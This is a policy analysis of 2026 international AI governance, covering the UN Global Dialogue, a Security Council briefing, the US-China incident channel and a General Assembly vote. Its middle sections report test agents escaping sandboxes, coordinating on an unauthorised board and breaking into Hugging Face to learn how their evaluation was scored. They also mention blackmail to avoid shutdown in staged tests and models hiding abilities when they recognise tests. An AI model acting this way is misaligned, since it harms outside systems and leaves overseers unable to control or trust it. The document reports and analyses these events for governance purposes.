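In January, months before the Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements and recommended treating the first two meetings as one process. The organisers partly avoided such a format by holding moderated panels and smaller thematic sessions, with up to two running at once. But panellists on safety had three minutes each, enough to state a position but not to test somebody else's. Governments and others who wanted to comment after the panels had to sign up in advance, according to the United Nations transcript of another session.

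Civil society groups also wanted more substance, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes their request for red lines in the Summary. They proposed bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. They also asked for human rights impact assessments before organisations use AI, and suggested that the co-chairs attend the Internet Governance Forum to hear from more people before the next meeting. The other bans fell within the Dialogue's scope, but the ban on AI that uses lethal force would have met a legal objection, at least for armies, because the Dialogue cannot deal with military AI.

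The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) made a different complaint on behalf of developing countries. The organisation wanted governments to carry out their existing commitments, with money and measurable progress. On that view, funding those commitments would matter more than setting new red lines. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, some participants found the Geneva talks abstract, while others saw them as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance.

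López defended the open format in remarks that IT-Online published, saying that the meeting owed its credibility to an "open and participatory process". Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that, before the meeting, she described it as a forum meant to produce tangible outcomes. Gill told the safety session that the Dialogue was not a "top-down platform" and that AI needed a newer approach than the multilateral model of the 1950s.

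There is a good case for holding a first meeting without negotiations. Diplomats who have to agree on a text tend to defend their governments' positions, and many of the governments in Geneva had never taken part in a serious discussion of frontier AI. Ministers can more easily admit that their regulators do not understand a test result when they are not negotiating a text about it. The United States might also have stayed away if the meeting had looked like global rule-making.

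But the format suited governments that wanted nothing to happen, since they could make a speech without having to refuse any proposal. It also left the co-chairs with little to report as common ground except what nobody disputed. They could have partly answered the critics without any negotiation. Alongside the four areas, they could have listed the specific proposals on testing, incidents and red lines, with the governments that supported each, which would have given everyone a starting point for 2027.

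### What is due in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and this time governments are supposed to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Its co-chairs have to hold consultations on these, using the Geneva summary as one source. The understandings would not be binding, but states would have endorsed them, which they have not done with the co-chairs' four areas.

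The Panel should publish its first comprehensive report in time for the meeting. It also plans briefs on topics including child safety, the environment and whether governance instruments work. The last could be the most useful for risk management, because the Panel has already found that evidence on that question is limited.

States will then review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and may decide whether to continue the terms of reference of both bodies. Under the 2025 resolution, the Panel's members serve until early 2029, but states have fixed a place and date for only one more Dialogue. If states do not extend the Dialogue, the Panel could still be writing annual reports after the meetings where it is supposed to present them have ended.

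## July to September 2026: AI incidents bring loss of control before the Security Council

Within a week of the Global Dialogue's close in Geneva, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where programmers share AI models. Until then, UN diplomats had mostly discussed loss of control as a future possibility. On 23 September, eleven weeks after the Dialogue, the Security Council met to discuss loss of control.

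### What happened, and who knew when

The agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes, closed test environments meant to keep them away from real systems, during an internal evaluation in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds.

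METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to work out how the evaluation was scored.

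This was a small and partial loss of control. The agents acted outside human direction, but people could stop them once they knew what was happening. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This is a problem for any scheme that relies on developers to report their own accidents, because the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew it was responsible.

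In another case, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached real systems belonging to outsiders during tests.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened both public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express. The site was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The public learned of the intrusion between 85 and 114 days after it happened. Albanese's government may have known earlier, but the newspaper does not say when OpenAI told it.

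No treaty in force required OpenAI or the US government to warn Australia. Incident reports under the EU's code of practice go to the European Commission, so they would not automatically have reached the Australian government.

### Türk asks for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September that he shared the concern of people in the industry that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity': UN rights chief* describes an AI system that escapes its test environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "too powerful".

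The escapes are the stronger example because they had happened on real networks, while the best-known cases of blackmail came from staged tests with fictional companies.

Türk demanded that, at a minimum, "countries hosting AI and those involved in its supply chains" agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security between companies, and he promised to write to the companies and urge them to reduce risks immediately. The Reuters journalist Emma Farge reported that he did not explain which dangers he had in mind. A spokesperson for his office mentioned failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a sign that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.

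His office normally examines how a particular use of technology affects particular people, much as an impact assessment does. On 7 September he spoke about the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. He also continued the older approach by asking governments to consider how AI affects employment, democracy and the environment.

The choice of countries was practical. Frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and the specialised machines and chips they need come from a few places, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. An agreement among so few would be easier to reach than one among all 193 UN members. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and the Trump administration had withdrawn from the work of the Human Rights Council the year before and, like Russia, had opposed Türk's second term. The US government, which had the most influence over frontier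 developers, was therefore the least likely to act at his request.

Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) describes how states also brought their own AI initiatives to the same session and competed to shape global rules. Two months later, on 19 November, Türk called the way people run AI almost medieval, according to the headline of Euronews' *BM insan hakları şefi Türk* (2026).

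When world leaders met in New York in late September, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to a UN count cited in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality. The Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, so diplomats had an account of it from a UN body as well as from the companies.

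### The briefing of 23 September

The Security Council had held several meetings on AI since Britain's in 2023. The United States convened the second formal one in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes. South Korea organised a debate in September 2025 that covered military uses, disinformation and unequal access. France, which held the presidency in September 2026, called the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting.

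Bengio spoke first and asked for more than any other speaker. The published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, proposes that governments license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy. They would also have to report all security incidents and carry liability insurance. States would agree on a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one.

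The words "safe to train" matter because a licence required before training would cover the stage that the Council of Europe's treaty largely exempts as research. Outsiders would have found most of the summer's incidents hardest to see at that stage.

In July, as the Panel's co-chair, Bengio had declined to recommend policy. He was free to recommend it in his own name, but a government that dislikes licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the Panel's evidence too.

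Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared by video. He saw two main dangers, misuse and models that their developers can no longer control, and considered both serious enough for the Council to address. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists three of his suggestions: narrow agreements that every state could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology; and common global standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds stronger verification and an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents.

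The Next Web's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (2026) reports that he also promised Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it releases is safe. Seven months earlier, the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new promise is about release, but Anthropic's own four incidents happened during tests, so a diplomat could reasonably have asked whether the company would also slow down before release.

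Sam Altman of OpenAI offered fewer specifics, although his company's agents had caused the best-known incidents. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, an OpenAI executive had told reporters the day before that Altman would urge governments to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and companies' safeguards. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments had to shape them. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else". BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes his appeal to rival countries to cooperate, as they had over earlier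 powerful technologies.

Clément Delangue spoke as the head of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he considered unequal access to powerful AI a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. His company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards that make a model refuse to discuss an attack can hinder defenders as much as attackers. Delangue also objected to "fear-based narratives" and to describing AI in human or science-fiction terms.

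### What the states wanted

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected a global regulatory scheme. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to focus on sharing best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he had also rejected "centralized control" at the 2025 debate. President Trump had told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would not accept a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

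There are good arguments for this position. The UN employs few people who could test a frontier model, and the Panel works from published research. A national government can hire specialists, question a company's staff under oath and fine the company, and most of the leading developers are subject to American law. A global rule would need the consent of rivals who might break it secretly. Once adopted, it would be hard to change, while the systems it covers change every few months. According to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, Kratsios also argued that rapid progress was no reason to hold the technology back with new global structures.

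The Australian case is the best answer to him. A well-staffed Australian agency might have protected the Medicare portal better, but it had no authority to inspect an American company's test. Australia needed a warning from abroad, which doesn't require a world regulator. The United States seemed to accept part of this argument, since it was already discussing an arrangement with China to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

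China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for states to give development and security equal importance. The case for emergency arrangements is strong, because if an AI agent from one country is inside another country's hospital network, officials need to know already whom to call. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance. But Fu's terms are broad enough that Beijing could support all of them without allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

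Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

Developing countries had set out different priorities at the Council's debate in September 2025, which the Associated Press covered in *AI's double-edged sword*, published by WSOC-TV. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, wanted the Council to promote safeguards that keep humans in charge of military AI. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia, which was still a Council member in 2026, warned of "digital colonialism" and asked for partnerships to let poorer countries share in the technology. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules.

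Kratsios's advice to build national capacity first is reasonable for a country with many computer scientists in its universities. But given Attaf's figure, the same advice could leave the other 45 members without protection for years, unless richer countries pay for much of the work.

### What the Council could do, and what it did

France argued that AI falls within the Security Council's mandate because it makes cyber, biological and chemical knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain. A European diplomat told Reuters that the meeting's central question was whether algorithms interacting with one another could one day start a war.

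The Security Council has stretched its mandate further than this before. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, even though the outbreak had no military cause. In 2004 it passed resolution 1540, which obliges every state, without ratification by its parliament, to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups.

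A resolution of the same kind could require states to license frontier developers, or to tell each other within three days if an agent escapes. The Council could also investigate an incident under Article 34 of the UN Charter if it thought the incident might endanger peace, or it could set up a working group, as Yi Zeng had suggested in 2023. But the United States could veto a binding resolution and had just explained why it would.

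The Council can also take milder steps, such as a statement by its president, which needs the agreement of all 15 members and creates no new legal duty by itself. Smaller groups can speak only for themselves. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses one example, a joint statement on AI by Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece on 31 December 2025.

The Council did none of this on 23 September. France had convened a briefing, and the Council does not take decisions at briefings. RMF24 reports that the meeting produced neither an agreement nor a common limit on the pace of AI development. The meeting did not change OpenAI's duties under international law.

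### Testing one red line

Maria Ressa, who later became the Panel's other co-chair, had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed it, including Bengio. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with strong enforcement.

The Global Call left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested examples. Some concern what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance or giving a system command of nuclear weapons, and others concern what a system can do by itself, such as copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown.

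Amodei's ban on using AI to make biological weapons is the narrowest proposal the Council heard, so it should be among the easiest to put into practice.

Read literally, the ban adds little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to make biological weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw the same activity by private groups. Terrorists who ignore these rules would also ignore the ban. It would add something only if it bound developers. For example, it could forbid companies to release a model that raises novices' success rate in an agreed laboratory task by more than five percentage points, compared with novices who have only the internet.

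Governments would have to decide on every part of that sentence. The task has to be a harmless substitute that experts accept as a fair guide to the dangerous one. Vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge, so governments might allow exceptions for approved users. They would also have to decide whether "release" includes use by a company's own staff. The choice of five points rather than three or ten is a political one, which scientists can inform.

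**Measurement.** Suppose testers give 100 novices access to the internet and another 100 access to both the internet and the model. Ten succeed in the first group and 20 in the second. The model seems to raise the success rate by ten percentage points, twice the limit. But with groups this small, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 19.8 points, so the developer could fairly argue that the test had not shown a breach.

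If the testers recruit 400 people for each group and see the same rates, the range narrows to between 5.1 and 14.9, so all of it is above the limit, though only just. A regulator could act on that result, but the test would have taken 800 volunteers, and the developer might have another model ready a few months later. The model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do.

A foreign government could fairly easily check whether a company released the same model that it tested, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. To find out whether the test was honest, outside experts would have to repeat it, which requires the company's consent or a law. The hardest thing to check would be whether somebody had trained another model in secret. That would require monitoring large computing centres and chip sales, which states have not agreed to do. None of these checks would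 help with an open-weight model whose users had removed its safeguards.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because an inspector can run the same test on the same model repeatedly, whereas a laboratory can be clean by the time inspectors arrive.

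So Amodei's line could work, at considerable expense, for developers that declare their models. It would not have prevented any of the incidents that led to the meeting, because none of them involved biology.

Türk's example, an AI system that escapes its test environment, comes closer. It is easier to define, because entering someone's computer without permission is already a crime in most countries, and the victim's records will often show the intrusion. But a developer crosses this line by accident. A flat prohibition would give little guidance on what to do next, so the rule would need a consequence, such as requiring the company to stop testing the model until outside experts confirm that it has fixed the fault. Such a rule would be more like grounding an aircraft type after a crash than banning a weapon.

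### Objections and replies

Critics can say that a call for "agreed red lines" commits nobody until someone writes the lines down. Supporters can answer that treaties often begin with a general prohibition and add the detail later. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with lists of chemicals that its parties can revise by a simpler procedure than a full amendment. An AI agreement could combine a broad ban with tests and thresholds, revised in a similar way to keep them from going out of date, but governments would still have to agree on the first set.

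Enforcement is the harder problem, because the Security Council cannot realistically act against a permanent member's companies. Türk's approach avoids the Council. If the countries that host developers and those that supply the chips agreed on a limit, each could enforce it at home and refuse to supply anyone who exceeded it. States might comply so that their rivals would too. But this would work only if each side could see what the other was doing, and an agreement without the United States would cover little.

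Bengio's licensing proposal would require a developer to make its case before it starts, rather than relying on a regulator to catch violations of a red line. But the Panel had found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, so a regulator who took "demonstrate that it is safe" literally might have to refuse every application for the most capable agents. Some supporters would welcome that result, while Kratsios would regard it as confirming his point. In practice, officials would probably accept something short of proof, and the argument would then be about how much evidence to require.

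Insurance has a similar difficulty. If a €100 billion attack has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is €10 million a year, and a large developer could easily pay a premium of that size. But few insurers could pay out €100 billion. For nuclear power, governments capped operators' liability and, in many countries, provided public money above the cap, so taxpayers may end up covering the largest losses from AI too.

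Some people suspect that AI companies ask for rules because rules help them. A licence that cost €10 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns €10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns €20 million. Warnings of great danger also advertise a powerful product. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. His reply is convincing for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim and METR both examined. It is less convincing for forecasts of what AI will do in two years, which nobody can validate yet.

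Lawmakers can reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting small ones, as California does with its revenue threshold. They can also consider how much each proposal would burden the person who makes it. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would burden Anthropic little, because the company says it already tests its models for dangerous biological abilities. Delangue's defence of open models suits his company, which distributes them. Bengio, who does not run a frontier developer, proposed requiring a licence before training, which would burden those developers more than any other proposal.

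## September to December 2026: a US-China channel and a divided vote at the General Assembly

On 25 September, two days after the Security Council's briefing on loss of control, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. Australia had needed such a warning in June, but the channel includes only the United States and China. At the United Nations, meanwhile, Russia proposed a resolution on AI that divided governments far more than the vote on the Panel's members had in February.

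### What the two governments agreed

During Trump's visit to China in May, the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They had held one such meeting before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at that meeting and treated it as a matter of national security. Beijing seemed to treat it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks.

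This time the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did much of the preparation. He met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, and they discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Arab48 reports that Bessent had in mind the dangers of AI agents that go out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

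The White House published the American account of the summit as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's lines on AI, and Lianhe Zaobao gives the Chinese version.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
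| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports Beijing's reply that it "attaches importance" to the new term. The ministry still used "AI" in its own text.

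Trump seems to use "superintelligence" only as a better name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and under that definition neither government would have anything to report yet. The two texts therefore probably cover the same systems.

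The missing definition of an incident is a bigger problem. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The White House also did not name the agency that would answer a call. If a Chinese official called about an AI agent inside a power company's network, the person on duty in Washington would need a list of AI developers and the authority to contact them.

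Trump also set limits. He thought the United States was at least a year ahead of China and said, "I'm not looking to open it up." According to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, he had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

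### Bessent's November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent went further in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He said they were still establishing the incident channel.

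Such an exchange could be useful without giving away anyone's model. For example, American and Chinese testers both need a way to tell whether a model is hiding an ability because it has recognised the test. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a virus would be harder to share, because good questions describe dangerous steps. Test results would be harder still, since they would show which country was ahead and by how much, which Trump did not want to disclose.

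Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. VOA reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement.

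The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but so far it is known only from one official's account. "Involved" could also mean very little, since an officer with ten seconds to approve each target that a system recommends is involved in the decision but can hardly check it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless states define which decisions must stay with people.

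It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November, as both governments had announced. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange happened and covered AI. The governments may instead have meant a session between officials, but neither Sputnik's report of Bessent's speech nor VOA's account of Shenzhen mentions one.

### What a government can report

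Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in a Project Syndicate article, which the Slovenian newspaper Delo published, that a government can pass on only the incidents it hears about. They write that leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need.

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills to require this have stalled in Congress. On 29 September, four days after the summit announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

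No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". Lee and Hedlin note that the companies promised to find and fix safety problems without promising to notify a regulator, and that the accord sets no reporting deadlines. A separate White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is not a regulator either, but it is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents.

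The federal government would also struggle to verify what it heard. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main AI testing centre at $15 million. The centre's British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one.

California's law requires reports, but it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can also count if a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

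The attack on Hugging Face would not qualify as a loss of control under California's law, because it injured nobody. Lawyers could argue over whether it involved deception, because the agents had used an unauthorised message board during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The law's definition may therefore not cover the kind of incident that led to the US-China channel.

The EU's definition is wider and includes serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An incident with a model that is not yet on the EU market is a harder case.

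China has strong powers over its technology companies. Its general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators no more than four hours to report a serious incident. Regulators wrote these rules mainly for attacks on an operator's own network, so a developer whose AI agents had broken into someone else's network might claim that the rules did not apply.

| Rules | What a developer must report | Who receives the report | Longest deadline |
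|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nothing specific to AI safety | Nobody | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing to a regulator | Nobody | None |
| California | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
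| China's general cybersecurity rules | Serious network incidents | Cyberspace regulators | 4 hours for most operators |

Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and enter the network of a Chinese port. The company notices and stops them four days later. If the incident meets California's definition, the company has up to 15 more days to tell state officials, who may then pass the report to the federal government. By then the port could have gone 19 days without knowing which of its passwords the agents copied or whether they left a way back in.

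The port might well notice first, as Hugging Face did. China would then use the channel to ask whether the agents were American, and federal officials would have to ask one company after another. The answer would still be worth having, because without it Beijing could mistake a failed test for an attack by the US government.

A company that voluntarily reports an embarrassing accident to the US government now also has to consider that officials may tell the Chinese government. Its lawyers will probably advise it to keep quiet unless the law requires a report and limits how officials may use it. The Trump administration has instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that provide the only compulsory reports American officials can expect.

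China's difficulty is more organisational. According to Lee and Hedlin, several agencies share supervision of AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the science ministry. Many of the best specialists work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Officials from the internet regulator and the planning agency have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

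Many leading Chinese models also have open weights. If a criminal group downloads one and uses it to attack an American bank, the developer will have nothing to report, because it cannot see what users do with their own copies. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a scheme for deciding how and when to release a model. Developers could publish a "green" model in full, but would release a "yellow" one in stages, beginning with vetted researchers, and hold back a "red" one until a review was complete.

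Lee and Hedlin want the United States to require testing of the most advanced models. They also want an industry association or a government agency to choose and pay the outside auditors, so that auditors do not depend on the companies they examine. For China, they suggest that the internet regulator set the reporting rules while technical bodies develop the tests. Each government could take these steps without waiting for the other, and they would then have much more to share through the channel.

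### The vote in the Second Committee

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on supporting the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru. The 13-paragraph draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle.

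The more contentious part of the draft concerns access to AI. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the draft opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for developing countries to have wider access. The published accounts do not mention testing, incident reports or loss of control, so the draft seems to have added little to risk management beyond its support for the two UN bodies.

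Seventy-nine states, including Brazil, China, India and Mexico, voted for the draft, and 57 voted against it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, counts 47 abstentions, while Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave 42. With 47 abstentions, the total is 183 states, close to the turnout in two other votes the committee took at the same time. But EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions in one of those votes, on trade, so someone may have copied the number from one line to the other.

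The difference does not affect the result, because the Assembly does not count abstentions when calculating a majority. It does matter for Russia's claim, made by Chumakov, that most delegations did not believe the arguments of the countries trying to delay decisions. On either count, about 100 of the delegations that took part did not vote for his draft, and the 79 that did make up 41% of the UN's members.

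Supporters mainly appealed to fairness. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting the rules for it. Chumakov told Sputnik that the states in favour did not want a few governments and companies to decide their digital future. Russia also denied that the draft would create duplicate processes.

Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process may be the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote itself showed there was no consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

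The procedural complaint has some merit. The Assembly had already settled the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue in 2025, and a second resolution on the same bodies could give diplomats two texts to quote against each other. Mexico seems to have had a similar worry, because it voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates.

The 57 votes should not be read as opposition to the Panel. In February the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Shorouk News. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. In November many of them voted the same way as the United States, but mostly for different reasons. A Russian draft was also likely to lose European votes, whatever its content, while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

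Zambia, which gave perhaps the most useful explanation of its vote, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. A resolution about equal access does little for a government that cannot afford to send a delegation to New York.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), published on 2 December, reports only the committee's vote, and no plenary result had appeared by then. The draft should pass unless many states change their votes, because the same states sit in both bodies and a simple majority is normally enough. It would still be only a recommendation, and most of the countries with leading AI companies had voted against it.

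### China's case for the UN, and its own organisation

China supported the draft and has long wanted the UN to be the main place for making rules on AI. The United States prefers narrow safety arrangements between particular governments, while China has usually called for a broad international system that includes ethical standards. On 28 September, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the new channel with Washington was closer to the American approach. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should remain the main channel and said that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

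China's argument is partly about power. At the Security Council in September, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian technology site CNews. In October China published the "Xiong'an Vision", which Mills describes as a call for UN-centred regulation and more open-source cooperation for developing countries. Many of the 118 governments that were outside every major AI initiative in 2024, and that have votes in the General Assembly, would find that attractive, because a free model they can run on their own computers is worth more to them than a promise of future access to an American one.

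China has its own interests too. In the UN's larger bodies it can usually find more support than the United States can, and free Chinese models make other countries more dependent on Chinese technology. American officials suspect that authoritarian governments would use global rules to spread their own methods of control, and can point to China's rules for chatbots, which mostly concern political content. But these officials have offered developing countries little say in any forum, which makes China's case easier to argue.

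China has also created a body outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Lianhe Zaobao's account of the September briefing describes it as recently established. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If all 28 also joined the organisation, they would make up less than a sixth of the UN's members.

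The organisation may mainly share models, training and computing power. That could support the UN's work, because regulators need technical skills before they can use the Panel's findings. But if it also began to write standards, developing countries would have to follow another forum with their same few experts, and China would need to explain how the organisation fits with the UN if it kept calling the UN the main channel. The organisation's value for frontier AI will depend on whether Chinese developers have to show it test results or report their accidents to it.

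### How long consensus can take

On 21 November, three days before the Second Committee voted, governments in Geneva ended a week of talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They agreed to spend two more years working out elements of a possible accord. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to start in 2026.

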